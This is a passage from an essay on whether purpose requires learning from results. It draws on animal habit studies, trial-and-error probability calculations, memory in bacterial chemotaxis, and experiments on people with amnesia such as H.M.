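This is the best evidence that a docile creature can lack a purpose. Perry would have to count the well-practised press as purposive, because the rat presses as a result of what pressing used to bring. The rat is also still docile, since it will normally stop if pressing starts to deliver the pellets it has turned against. But it does not use what it already knows to avoid that result in the first place.

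The rat may still have some purpose. It is hungry, and it might be pressing to get food in general, without any thought of these particular pellets. McDougall would probably have said something like this, because he denied that an acquired ability can drive behaviour by itself. He was arguing against the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who thought that anyone who learns to do something also acquires a tendency to do it. McDougall's counterexample was a man who learns nursery rhymes as a child but doesn't recite them for years, until he has children and a reason to. The rat's habit of pressing seems to fit Woodworth's view better than McDougall's, though the rat's hunger makes it hard to be certain.

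### A belief and a desire

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned this reasoning into a general standard in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They proposed two criteria: to count as intentional, an animal's act must depend on a belief about what it brings about and on a desire for that outcome. Roughly, researchers test for the belief by changing what the act produces, and for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome.

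An experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986 shows why the belief needs its own test. He made a food bowl move in the same direction as a chick but twice as fast, so the chick could reach the food only by running away from it. The chicks kept chasing the bowl and largely failed to learn to turn round. Their running did not depend on whether it brought them closer to the food, and in that respect it was like the movement of James's iron filings, even though the chicks persisted, certainly wanted the food and looked highly purposive.

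A rat with moderate practice that stops pressing for pellets it no longer wants does better on both criteria. The rat with 500 rewarded presses fails the criterion of desire. The migrating bird presumably fails both criteria if it flies south by a fixed rule.

Neither criterion requires feeling. In this test, a desire is whatever combines with the belief to produce the act and fades when the outcome loses its value. The rat may feel disgust at the thought of the pellets, or nothing until it tastes one. Someone who thinks purpose needs foresight can therefore leave Stout's question about feeling open. They have also replaced McDougall's vague notion of anticipation with a kind of anticipation that an experiment could show to be absent.

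### The trouble with finding habits in people

Researchers now widely distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes goal-directed actions as ones that people plan and perform to get an outcome, and that typically change when the outcome's value changes. Habits save mental effort but lack this flexibility.

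Numerous studies have produced habits in healthy rats by overtraining them, but this has been surprisingly hard to show in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) noted the lack of a similar body of work in people and reported five failed attempts to produce habits in them this way. Some of these attempts used a "slips-of-action" task, in which people learn which key to press for each picture in order to win something. They are then told that some of the winnings no longer count, and if they still press for the pictures that go with those winnings, that is a slip. Longer training did not produce more slips, and overtraining did not produce habits in a task with real food either.

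*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports the same result from further experiments. Repetition did not make people's responses less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value. It did make the responses feel more automatic, and people who reported more automaticity also made more slips. Repetition may therefore have had an effect that the main measure was too coarse to detect. The paper suggests that a measurable habit may need far more repetitions than a laboratory usually allows, over weeks or months. It also notes that more than one laboratory has found the effect in rats, but that it does not always replicate.

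Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, in a paper published in July 2026, raise the opposite difficulty. If an experimenter does not devalue the outcome thoroughly, people will keep responding because they still want it, and the experimenter will mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. For example, someone who has eaten a lot of chocolate but would like one more piece is not pressing the chocolate button out of habit. Experimenters can check whether rats still want pellets by offering them some, but it is harder to tell whether a person still wants points on a screen.

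Some behaviour that looks habitual may therefore be purposive, and researchers may have missed some real habits because the training was too short. The evidence about overtraining is thus weaker than Adams's result alone suggests, and it is much weaker for people than for rats.

The argument against Perry requires only one learned response that continues after the creature has stopped wanting what the response brings. Even if Adams's rats turned out to be unusual, Perry's definition would still count any such response as purposive, which seems wrong.

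### What the learning theorist can say

None of this shows that a creature could have purposes without learning. Someone who thinks learning is necessary can accept everything said here about the overtrained rat, and reply that it has learned but lacks something else that purpose requires.

They can also point out that the test for foresight relies on learning at every stage. The rat with 100 rewarded presses knows what the lever brings because it has pressed it before, and it knows that the pellets are bad because it became ill after eating them. If an experimenter erased both lessons before the test, the rat would have no basis for foresight. Likewise, the kitten that forgets each visit cannot claw the wire loop in the belief that this will open the door.

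Even the desire may have to come from experience. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported that rats which fell ill after a single session of pressing for a sugary reward later pressed less only if they had tasted the reward again in the meantime. The illness had apparently changed how the reward would taste to them, but they had to discover this before it affected their pressing. McDougall himself wrote that valuation has its roots in the past history "of the individual and of the race", although by including the race he left room for wants that no individual has learned.

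This is a good reply for rats and levers, but it shows only how rats come to know the results of their actions. Other creatures might come to know them differently. In the slips-of-action task, people stop pressing because they are told that an outcome no longer counts, and nothing they did has to go wrong first. Tolman's man in the burning hotel may likewise head for stairs he has never used. The two criteria do not rule out a creature that is born knowing what one of its acts will do, although it would be hard to recognise.

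It would be hard because the test separates what the animal knows about an act from what it wants. Suppose someone had made Batchelder's squirrel dislike the taste of kernels before it ever opened a nut, perhaps by mixing ground kernels into its milk. If it did not know that the shell held a kernel, it would still have gnawed for half an hour. Its gnawing would then not be intentional by Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, and Perry's definition implies the same about a first nut. They would disagree about the squirrel's five-hundredth nut. Perry would be more certain than ever that it was gnawing for the sake of the kernel, while Heyes and Dickinson would want to know whether it still liked kernels.

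## What trial and error can achieve without memory

Batchelder's squirrel could not have known which part of the shell would give way when it gnawed at its first nut. An animal with a new problem has to begin with something close to guessing. How long it then takes to solve the problem depends on what it remembers of its failures and successes, and in simple cases we can calculate exactly how much time each kind of memory saves.

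### One act in ten

Suppose an animal in a box can do ten different things, only one of them opens the door, and nothing indicates which. If it forgets every try, it has one chance in ten each time. Let *T* be the average number of tries it needs. It always makes the first try, and nine times out of ten it is then back where it started, with *T* tries still to go on average:

*T = 1 + (9/10)T*

This gives *T* = 10. With *N* acts to choose from, the average is *N*.

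An animal that remembers its failures for the length of the episode never repeats one. With ten possible acts, the right one is equally likely to come first, second or anywhere up to tenth, so the animal needs (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10, or 5.5, tries on average. With *N* acts, the average is (*N* + 1)/2.

Now suppose someone shuts the animal in twenty times, and the same act always works.

| What the animal remembers | Tries in the first episode | Tries in each later episode | Total for 20 episodes |
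|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Failed acts, within an episode only | 5.5 | 5.5 | 110 |
| The successful act, between episodes only | 10 | 1 | 29 |
| Both | 5.5 | 1 | 24.5 |

Remembering failures can only about halve the search, however many acts there are. Over a single episode, it saves more tries than remembering the successful act. After two episodes, both kinds of memory have led to an average total of 11 tries, and from the third onwards remembering the successful act gives the lower total. The totals are equal after the second episode whatever *N* is.

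An animal that forgets its failures can take much longer than average to escape. It has about a 12% chance of still being in the box after twenty tries, whereas an animal that remembers its failures always gets out by the tenth try.

In *Learning and Memory*, a page of his book *The Society of Mind*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky describes the same two needs. We must keep track of what we have just done, or we may repeat the same steps, and we need a record of how we solved a problem for when a similar one comes up. He adds that we must somehow maintain our goals. All four animals in the table do this, because hunger and confinement keep prompting them to get out, whereas a person can walk into a room and forget why.

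Minsky also points out that reward cannot explain how an animal first comes to perform the rewarded act. In the table, remembering the successful act does not help in the first episode, because there is no success to remember yet. This supports Stout's view that varied effort must come before learning from results.

It can be hard to tell from a searcher's behaviour whether it remembers its failures. *Visual search has memory* reports a study that tracked people's eye movements as they looked for a target among other items, to test whether they search without remembering where they have already looked. They returned to some items, but the pattern did not fit a search without memory. Many of the returns were to the target itself, which suggests that people remembered which items they had not identified properly. A repeated try is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, which also matters when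 interpreting the repeated errors of people with amnesia.

### Keeping what is already right

A forgetful animal can manage when one lucky act is enough. It does much worse when several things have to be right at once.

Suppose the door opens only when twenty two-way switches are all in the right position. An animal that resets all of them at random on every try has one chance in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of opening the door each time. It would need about a million tries on average, or about twelve days at one try a second.

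If it leaves alone any switch that is already right and resets only the others, it needs about six. The first try leaves ten switches wrong on average, the second leaves five, and the number keeps halving. After *t* tries, the chance that any one switch is right is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, so the chance that all twenty are right is

*(1 − (1/2)ᵗ)²⁰*

This is about 28% after four tries, 53% after five and 73% after six. The average number of tries is 5.7.

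The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, used a calculation of this kind to argue that a brain cannot adapt all at once. He imagined a system of *N* parts, each with a chance *p* of becoming stable in any second. If all the parts have to become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/*pᴺ* seconds. If they can become stable one after another, each staying stable while the next one settles, the average wait is *N/p* seconds. With a thousand parts and a chance of one half, the first wait is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries and the second is 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. (Ashby printed about 8 minutes, which does not fit his formula, but the error does not affect his argument.) If the parts can all settle independently, as the switches do, the wait is only seconds.

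This quantifies Stout's principle that a process can advance only if the results of its earlier stages persist. But the calculation assumes that each switch gives its own signal, such as a lamp that lights when that switch is right. If a single lamp lights only when all twenty switches are right, the animal has no partial success to preserve. It could still remember every failed combination, but that would only cut the average to about 524,000 tries and would require an enormous record.

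A little more information makes a great difference. Suppose a dial shows how many switches are right, but not which ones. The animal can flip one switch at a time, leaving it if the number rises and putting it back if the number falls. It will finish in 21 tries at most and has to remember only the last reading.

If each switch has its own lamp, also remembering failures would reduce the number of tries from six to two, because a two-way switch that is wrong in one position must be right in the other. How much an animal gains from memory therefore depends on how much it can learn from its failures.

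Ashby also considered an animal that faces several environments in turn. A cat hunts mice, which tend to run into corners, and birds, which fly upwards. If it can keep only one way of behaving, it has to find one that suits both, as a snake's movement suits both undergrowth and water. Suppose each way of behaving has one chance in ten of suiting each environment, and finding one that suits a single environment takes a second on average. Finding one that suits all three of three environments would take 100 seconds on average, and finding one that suits all twenty of twenty would take more than three billion centuries. An animal that could store a separate way of behaving for each of the twenty environments, and recognise which one it was in, would need only about twenty seconds of searching.

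### When the right act sometimes fails

In these examples, an act that works once always works. Suppose instead that pressing one lever brings food 80% of the time and pressing another brings it 20%, and the animal doesn't know which is which.

An animal with no memory can do no better than 50% on average. Suppose it presses the left lever a fraction *q* of the time. Its success rate is 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) if the left lever is better, and 0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) if the right lever is better. These two rates add up to 1, and the animal is equally likely to face either arrangement, so its expected success rate is one half whatever *q* is.

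Remembering one outcome is enough to improve on this. Suppose the animal presses the same lever again after a success and switches after a failure, a rule known as "win-stay, lose-shift". It leaves the better lever after 20% of presses there and the worse lever after 80% of presses there. In the long run it must switch equally often in each direction, so if it spends a fraction *x* of its presses on the better lever,

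*0.2x = 0.8(1 − x)*

and *x* is 0.8. Its success rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

The American statistician Herbert Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analysed this rule for a gambler who wins a dollar for each head and can toss either of two coins of unknown bias. If the coins land heads with probabilities *a* and *b*, the long-run success rate is

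*(a + b − 2ab)/(2 − a − b)*

He compared win-stay, lose-shift with choosing a coin at random and sticking to it "come what may". In the worst case, a gambler who ignores outcomes loses 50 cents a toss by not knowing which coin is better, while one who follows win-stay, lose-shift loses about 17 cents.

The rule helps much less when even the better act usually fails. If the two levers work 20% and 10% of the time, an animal following the rule succeeds 15.3% of the time, compared with 15% for an animal with no memory. The animal fails so often that it switches after most presses, even on the better lever. An animal in a difficult puzzle box would have the same trouble, because a single failure is weak evidence of whether an act is worth repeating.

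With unlimited memory, the gambler can eventually do as well as if they had known the better coin from the start. Robbins's method is to toss whichever coin has the higher average so far, but to return to each coin at fixed, increasingly rare times. Without these checks, a good coin that happened to start badly might never be tossed again.

Robbins then asked in 1956 how well someone could do if they remembered only a fixed number of recent outcomes. Smith and Pyke (1965), in *The Robbins-Isbell Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Finite Memory*, found rules that were uniformly better than the earlier ones. Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, solved a related version, in which memory is a fixed number of internal states that the system can be in. One state amounts to no memory at all. For the two levers, their formula implies these limits:

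| Memory states | Most it can use the better lever | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 94% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% |

Win-stay, lose-shift needs two states, one for each lever, and here no other two-state rule can beat it. With three states, a system can come arbitrarily close to using the better lever 16 times out of 17. In the middle state it chooses at random. In each end state it nearly always presses one lever, and it moves back to the middle only when a rare press of the other lever succeeds. Cover and Hellman allowed the designer of a rule to know the two success rates, but not which lever has which. They thought that their best rules were very different from how people learn.

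A large memory does not always help this much. If the two acts succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, even a system with 500 states chooses the better one only about 73% of the time.

### Why outcomes have to leave a trace

All these results depend on the fact that past outcomes cannot affect a later choice unless some trace of them reaches it.

To see why, suppose that what an animal does on its *n*th try depends only on the situation *Eₙ* and on chance, which we can write as *Uₙ*:

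*Rₙ = f(Eₙ, Uₙ)*

If the earlier outcomes have affected neither *Eₙ* nor *Uₙ*, they have not affected the choice. If the experimenter switched from rewarding licking to rewarding scratching in Thorndike's box Z, a cat that retained nothing would go on licking and scratching as often as before.

If an act occurs because similar acts succeeded before, some trace of their success must have lasted. This is nearly true by definition, but it gives Perry's case a firm basis. It does not follow that a creature without such a trace has no purpose. Tolman's cat never improves but still gets out every time, and he thought that was enough to show purpose.

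In *The cognitive cell*, a review of bacterial behaviour, Lyon (2015) argues that an organism without memory cannot detect change, so its decisions to alter its behaviour can only be random. A thermostat is a counterexample, because it responds usefully to the current temperature without comparing it with an earlier one. A fixed response to the present situation can be far from random if that situation contains enough information.

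### How to do well without remembering

A memoryless search can succeed by stopping when it reaches its goal. The forgetful animal in the ten-act box eventually gets out, and once it is outside, nothing prompts it to try the other nine acts. The outcome changes what the animal does next only by changing its situation. If it is put back in the box, it has to start again, much as Ashby's machine, the homeostat, did when he returned it to conditions it had already adapted to.

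Stopping can also involve a very small memory. An animal using win-stay, lose-shift repeats an action until it fails, then switches, so its current action is the only record it needs. If someone interrupted it after each press and made it forget which lever it had been at, its success rate would fall back to 50%.

Inherited responses can do better than any of the memories in the first table. An animal born with a strong tendency to perform the right act needs 20 tries for 20 episodes, compared with 24.5 for one that remembers both failures and successes. Its ancestors' outcomes shaped this response, so their trace is in its genes. But if the box changes so that a different act opens the door, an animal that always performs the old one never gets out, while the most forgetful animal in the table still needs only ten tries on average.

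The trace can also be outside the animal. If nobody shuts the door after the first escape, a cat with no memory will get out faster the second time. Or suppose a kitten leaves a scent on every bar it paws and avoids any bar that smells of it. It never repeats a failure, so it needs 5.5 tries on average instead of 10, although its brain has kept no record of the failures. If someone washes the bars between tries, the average goes back to 10. An ant that follows a scent trail to food also benefits from past outcomes, which may be other ants' successes.

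These cases fit the general result, because the earlier outcomes have changed *Eₙ*, the situation in which the animal makes its next choice. The twenty switches can work like this too. They stay where the animal left them and the lamps show which are right, so the animal does not need to remember anything.

Partial success can persist in something that is not alive, such as Ashby's example of a crystal forming in a solution. Even the smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into place at once by chance. But once a crystal has started to form, another molecule can join it whatever the others are doing. The crystal builds on its earlier stages, yet few people would say that it is trying to grow. Retaining partial success explains how something unlikely can come about, but it is not enough for purpose.

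The distinction between inside and outside is less clear in a slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads out as a network of tubes. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould behaviour, describes how tubes near food thicken while those further away shrink. The thickened tubes can then affect how the organism responds to new food in the same direction, so the shape of its body serves as a record of where food was.

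Someone who thinks purpose requires learning has to decide whether using scent marks counts as learning. The scent-marking kitten passes a version of Perry's test, because its failures with some bars affect which bar it tries next. But the improvement depends on the bars as well as the kitten, and a stranger's scent on an untried bar would deter it just as well. It would be odd if washing the bars took away the kitten's purpose, especially when it goes on struggling as hard as before.

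### A bacterium that compares

Bacteria such as *E. coli* and *Salmonella* swim towards food, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how *E. coli* swims fairly smoothly for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and then swims again. When conditions improve while it is swimming, it delays the next tumble.

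A bacterium could detect an improvement by comparing the concentration of food at its two ends, or by comparing the concentration now with that a moment ago. Macnab and Koshland (1972) explained in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* why the first would be difficult. A bacterium is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. In a gradient to which it responds strongly, the concentrations at its two ends may differ by only one part in 10,000. At a low concentration, there may be only about 60 molecules of food near each end, and that number fluctuates by about eight by chance.

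Macnab and Koshland tested which comparison bacteria make by suddenly changing the concentration of serine, an amino acid that attracts *Salmonella*. They mixed the bacteria into a new solution in about a fifth of a second and began watching half a second after the flow stopped, when the serine concentration was the same everywhere. Bacteria that compared concentrations at their two ends would detect no difference and swim normally, while bacteria that compared the present concentration with a past one would behave as if they were moving through a gradient.

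The bacteria behaved as if they were in a gradient. After serine rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, they swam unusually smoothly, and after some increases they took as long as five minutes to return to normal. After serine fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently and kept changing direction, then recovered within about 12 seconds. Mixing without changing the serine concentration had no effect, so the mixing itself did not cause these responses. Two observers who did not know which change the bacteria had undergone each identified all 15 cases correctly.

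Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary "memory" and suggested that it could consist of two chemical responses, a fast one that reflects the present concentration and a slow one that lags behind. Later research identified the slow response. Food molecules bind to receptors and reduce the signal that causes tumbling. Enzymes then gradually add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which brings the signal back towards its usual level. Until the enzymes catch up, the number of tags reflects an earlier concentration.

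Estimates of how far back the comparison reaches depend on what researchers measure. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that normal *E. coli* cells compare roughly the last second with the three seconds before it. Mutants without the enzymes that add and remove the tags responded to concentrations in the last second but did not compare them with earlier ones. Another mutant responded to concentrations from at least 40 seconds back. *Bacterial chemotaxis considering memory effects* (2025) gives a distance of 500 micrometres over which memory matters and a swimming speed of 27 micrometres a second, which imply a time of about 19 seconds.

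A few seconds are enough because the bacterium moves. In four seconds it can cover about 50 times its own length, so the difference in concentration it has to detect is much larger than the difference between its two ends. It can move toward food without knowing where the food is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it swims only up or down a gradient, choosing at random after each tumble, and runs for 1.5 seconds when going up and 1 second when going down. On average, every 2.5 seconds of swimming then takes it as far up the gradient as it can swim in half a second.

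The bacterium's behaviour is very like win-stay, lose-shift, except that it shifts by turning in a random direction. It tends to keep going while conditions improve and to change direction when they get worse. This arguably meets Stout's condition that a process directed towards an end must not continue unchanged while it is failing.

### Whether this is learning

Some definitions of learning are broad enough to include the bacterium. Lyon gives a broad biological definition, a change in behaviour caused by experience, and a narrower one modelled on humans, which requires conditioning or the ability to change the rules that govern behaviour. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, a study of slime moulds, defines learning as requiring that a stimulus change a system's internal state and that the system then respond more appropriately to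 the same stimulus. It lists *E. coli* among the organisms that learn.

Unlike a thermostat, the bacterium can behave differently in the same surroundings depending on its past. A bacterium that has just come from a stronger serine solution into a 0.24 millimolar one will tumble repeatedly, while one that has been in the weaker solution for several minutes will swim normally.

What the bacterium retains, though, is a trace of the concentration, not of which act led to it. In the 1972 experiment the serine rose because two people pumped it in, and the bacteria responded as they would have if they had swum towards it. Their behaviour fits a rule of the form

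*Rₙ = f(Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁)*

where *Eₙ₋₁* stands for the concentration a few seconds earlier. The rule that Perry wanted also includes what the animal did and how it turned out.

One could object that the bacterium's heading supplies the missing part. While the bacterium swims in one direction, a rise in serine normally results from that swimming and makes it continue. On this view, it does learn from results, but only until the next tumble sends it off in a random direction. A successful run to the left does not make it more likely to go left next time.

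A bacterium's memory of the concentration can last longer than a single run. Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri (2011), in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember*, point out that several earlier models assumed this memory resets at each tumble, which experiments do not support. If each run counts as a try, what happened during one try can therefore affect how long the next one lasts. This memory within an episode is more than Tolman required of his cat.

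The bacterium's behaviour still falls short of docility, because its rule stays the same. Rising serine suppresses tumbling and falling serine encourages it, however often the bacterium has followed the rule and whatever the result. To test for docility, an experimenter would have to make rising serine repeatedly lead to something harmful, then see whether the same bacteria began to tumble when serine rose.

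## Trial and error in people with amnesia

Brain damage has left some people unable to recall what they were doing an hour ago. Craver and Rosenbaum (2018), in *Consent without memory*, describe people with severe episodic amnesia, who sometimes cannot remember a single event from their own lives and do not form memories of new ones. Some of them have kept their intellect and other abilities. They are the closest real cases to a creature that forgets each experience, so if such a creature has no purposes, we should expect these people to have trouble acting for an end.

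### What amnesia takes and what it leaves

The best-known patient is H.M., whose surgeon removed part of both temporal lobes in 1953 to treat severe epilepsy. According to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, he could afterwards hold information for a few minutes but could not form long-term memories. He could therefore remember things within a short episode, but at first he seemed to carry no memories from one episode to the next.

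The psychologist Brenda Milner found an exception. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* describes how she had H.M. trace the outline of a star while he watched it in a mirror and could not see his arm directly. He improved over three days, though each day he did not remember the task or find it familiar. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that people with amnesia learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people and could transfer the skill to a new pattern. H.M. still had the skill a year later. He presumably learned from results, since he could see when the pencil left the line.

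Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) reported that H.M. retained some memory of very simple mazes, but only if he could hold the whole sequence of turns in mind at once, and even then he learned extremely slowly.

The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède had described a more dramatic case early in the twentieth century, in a paper included as "Recognition and 'me-ness'" in Rapaport's *Organization and pathology of thought* (1951). His patient, a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, did not recognise him however often they met. One day he hid a pin in his hand and pricked her as they shook hands. After she had forgotten this, he held out his hand again and she pulled hers back, without knowing why.

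One painful handshake had changed her behaviour, much as one bad meal changed the jay's. But his outstretched hand may simply have become a signal for pain, as a bell becomes a signal for food in Pavlov's dogs, without her learning anything about the result of shaking hands. She would then have pulled back whether or not her own act had led to the prick. Claparède tried this on only one patient with one pin, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

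Psychologists call memory "explicit" when a person consciously recollects an experience, and "implicit" when the experience affects behaviour without being recollected. Amnesia mainly damages explicit memory, while many skills, habits and conditioned reactions survive. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* warns that it is circular to decide whether a task is implicit by seeing whether people with amnesia can do it. For the question of purpose, whether a task is implicit matters less than whether the results of these people's earlier actions change their later ones.

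### Guessing words

If implicit memory were enough for trial and error, people with amnesia should be able to learn from their mistakes. In *When implicit learning fails*, the psychologists Baddeley and Wilson (1994) suspected that these patients could not, and that eliminating errors is one of the main functions of explicit memory.

Baddeley and Wilson compared people with amnesia with healthy young and elderly people. Everyone had to learn which word went with opening letters such as "QU", which could begin many words. In the "errorful" condition, people guessed before they heard the right word. In the "errorless" condition, they heard it immediately. They were then tested nine times. All three groups did better when they had not guessed. The difference was greatest for the people with amnesia, and all 16 of them showed it.

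In *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, Page, Wilson and colleagues later reported a similar experiment with 23 people whose memories had been impaired for more than a year. Nine had severe impairments, meaning, among other things, that they could recall nothing of a short story after a delay. The other 14 had moderate impairments.

In the errorful condition, the experimenter might say that he was thinking of a five-letter word beginning with WA. The participant made three guesses, then heard the right word and wrote it down. If someone guessed the word straight away, the experimenter changed the answer. In the errorless condition, the experimenter might say that the word began with BL and was BLIND, and the participant wrote that down. Each condition had twelve words, and participants went through each set three times before the test.

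For half the words, the experimenter asked participants which five-letter word with that beginning came to mind first. For the other half, the experimenter asked which word they had written down. The wording made no reliable difference, so the table combines the results for both questions.

| Memory impairment | Correct after guessing | Correct after errorless learning |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 12% | 34% |
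| Moderate | 19% | 51% |

Healthy people who had never come across the words produced about 9% of them by chance, so after guessing, the severely impaired group did hardly better than if they had not studied at all. In a preliminary test with other words, this group had produced more than a quarter of the words after hearing each one once. The two tests were not identical, but three rounds of guessing and correction seem to have helped this group less than a single hearing.

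### Why the mistakes came back

Suppose a man sees WA and guesses WATER. The experimenter tells him that this is wrong and that the answer is WAGON. Both words are now more likely to come to mind when he next sees WA. Someone with an ordinary memory recalls that WATER was wrong, but a man with severe amnesia thinks of WATER easily without remembering that it was a mistake. If he says it again, it will come to mind even more easily. Over three rounds he may make as many as nine wrong guesses and write down the right word only three times.

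*A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* gives a neural version of this explanation. Connections between nerve cells get stronger when the cells are active together, so a response that follows a stimulus once is more likely to follow it again, even if the response was incorrect. This resembles Thorndike's law of exercise.

Page and colleagues checked the explanation in a second experiment by showing participants a list of words and asking which they had written down. The severely impaired group said yes to 78% of the words they had written and only 9% of entirely new words, so they could often tell that a word was familiar. But they also said yes to half of their own wrong guesses, which they had never written. Some of this confusion arose because the guesses began with the same letters as words they had written. After errorless learning, they said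 yes to 26% of another participant's wrong guesses, which also shared those opening letters. Having made the wrong guesses themselves seems to account for most of the rest.

In another task, participants rated some words for pleasantness and others for how easy they were to picture. When the severely impaired group felt sure they had seen a word, they correctly named the rating task it came from 46 times out of 77, which is not reliably better than chance. Healthy people were right 112 times out of 123. So these patients could recognise a word without knowing how they had come across it, as the explanation requires.

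Psychologists have disagreed about the role of explicit memory in errorless learning. Hunkin and colleagues argued in 1998 that errorless learning helps whatever explicit memory a patient has left. After the learning phase, they had asked people to complete fragments such as "– – T – S –", and found that earlier errors did not impair performance. Page and colleagues replied that the test could not have detected any impairment. If the right word is ARTIST and the earlier guesses were ARCHES and ARROWS, neither guess fits the fragment, so neither can interfere. They also pointed out that someone who remembered the guessing in enough detail would know which words had been wrong, and would not need protection from errors. Their reply is convincing, although a vague explicit memory might still bring several words to mind without the person knowing which was right.

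Lubinsky, Rich and Anderson (2009), in *Errorless learning and elaborative self-generation in healthy older adults*, measured the effect of old errors more directly. Nineteen people with mild memory impairment learned lists of words, and 20 minutes later they completed word beginnings with the first word that came to mind. Having guessed a wrong word earlier made them more likely to produce it. These people were much less impaired than Baddeley and Wilson's patients, so the results support the mechanism but do not show how strong it is in amnesia.

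### How well errorless learning has held up

The method also helped with more useful material. *Errorless learning in the rehabilitation of memory impaired people* (Wilson, Baddeley and colleagues, 1994) reported a group experiment and five individual cases. The five patients learned things like people's names, general knowledge and how to program an electronic memory aid, and each did better when the teacher prevented mistakes.

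Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022), in *Memory rehabilitation*, found similar benefits in studies of names, word lists and remembering to do things later. But the training takes a long time, and what patients learn may not carry over to everyday life. Teachers can rarely prevent every mistake, so "error-reducing" may be a better name than "errorless". Evidence for particular conditions can also be limited. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (2015) found only four studies of errorless learning for the syndrome, of mixed quality.

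However, *Functional network activity during errorless and trial‐and‐error color‐name association learning* mentions reports that trial and error had stronger and longer-lasting effects than errorless learning in people in their twenties and in people with early dementia. Even in the second experiment by Page and colleagues, moderately impaired people who had to say which word they had written down did about as well after guessing as after errorless learning. Guessing may help people who can still remember which guesses were wrong. If so, these results fit Baddeley and Wilson's idea better than they fit a general rule that mistakes harm learning.

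Perry would have trouble with the patients who kept repeating their mistakes. They seem to have become more likely to make a guess after it had failed, which is the opposite of being docile. Errorless learning does not show that they are docile either, because the patient learns the word without trying anything that could succeed or fail. Yet it would be very odd to deny that someone who says "WATER" is trying to guess the word. The patients understood the question and offered words that began with the right letters. They also seldom had trouble thinking of three guesses, so they could apparently keep track of their guesses for long enough to offer a different one.

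### Looking for dimes

H.M. spent a week trying to find dimes hidden under objects and did not improve. Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, showed him ten pairs of everyday objects, such as a sponge and a toy boat, mounted on small boxes. In each pair, a dime was always under the same object. The experimenters told him to win as many dimes as he could. Each pair came up only once in a block of ten tries, and the blocks were an hour or two apart, so he could not hold the answers in working memory from one block to the next.

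In the first of three experiments, H.M. pointed to his choices. He was right 60% of the time on the first day and 50% on the sixth. In the second, he had to reach out and move the object, and his score rose from 42% to 62%. But when the researchers repeated the second experiment six months later, he did not reliably improve, scoring 40% on the first day and 47% on the seventh. A second patient, P.N., did not learn either. Healthy people of H.M.'s age chose perfectly after no more than eight blocks.

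H.M. often said that he had picked the most useful object. The experimenters encouraged him to go by his "gut feeling" instead, but he mostly kept to his strategy. He did change his mind about which objects were useful. Hood and colleagues acknowledged that this strategy might have hidden some learning, but P.N. had no consistent strategy and still did no better than chance.

H.M. is a real case very like the kitten whose times never fall. In the last experiment he made 420 choices and did about as well as expected for a searcher with no memory of past results. Yet he was looking for the dime each time, and could give a reason for looking where he did. The reason was bad, but someone can have a bad theory about where the dimes are and still be looking for them.

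### Learning it in the end

Two other patients did learn after much more practice. In 2005, Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire reported on two people with extensive damage to the inner part of the temporal lobes, who practised a similar task with eight pairs of objects for many weeks. Neither could describe the task, the instructions or the objects at the start of a session, but both gradually improved, finishing with scores of 95% and 100% according to UCSD, the researchers' university.

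The experiments with H.M. and P.N. lasted a week or less, which may have been too short for learning to show. Hood and colleagues mention an earlier study by Squire and others in which people with amnesia showed no significant learning even after 20 days. The slow improvement is good evidence that the results of past choices can change a person's later choices even when the person remembers neither the past choices nor their results.

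When explaining his choices, one of the two patients pointed to his head and said that "somehow or another the hand goes for it". The learning was also rigid, as both patients' performance collapsed when the researchers changed the format of the task. It looks like a habit, but to be sure, the researchers would have had to test whether the behaviour persisted once the outcome was unwanted.

These two cases are awkward for anyone who identifies purpose with docility. H.M. could say what he was after and why he chose as he did but learned almost nothing from his results, while Bayley's patient learned from his results but could not explain his choices. Both were trying to pick the right object, because the experimenters had just asked them to. Yet it would be hard to argue that Bayley's patient, whose hand just went to the object, chose it more clearly for a purpose than H.M. did.

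### Wanting things later

Looking for a dime takes a few seconds. People with amnesia might be able to pursue a goal only while it is in front of them, and more distant goals might not matter to them.

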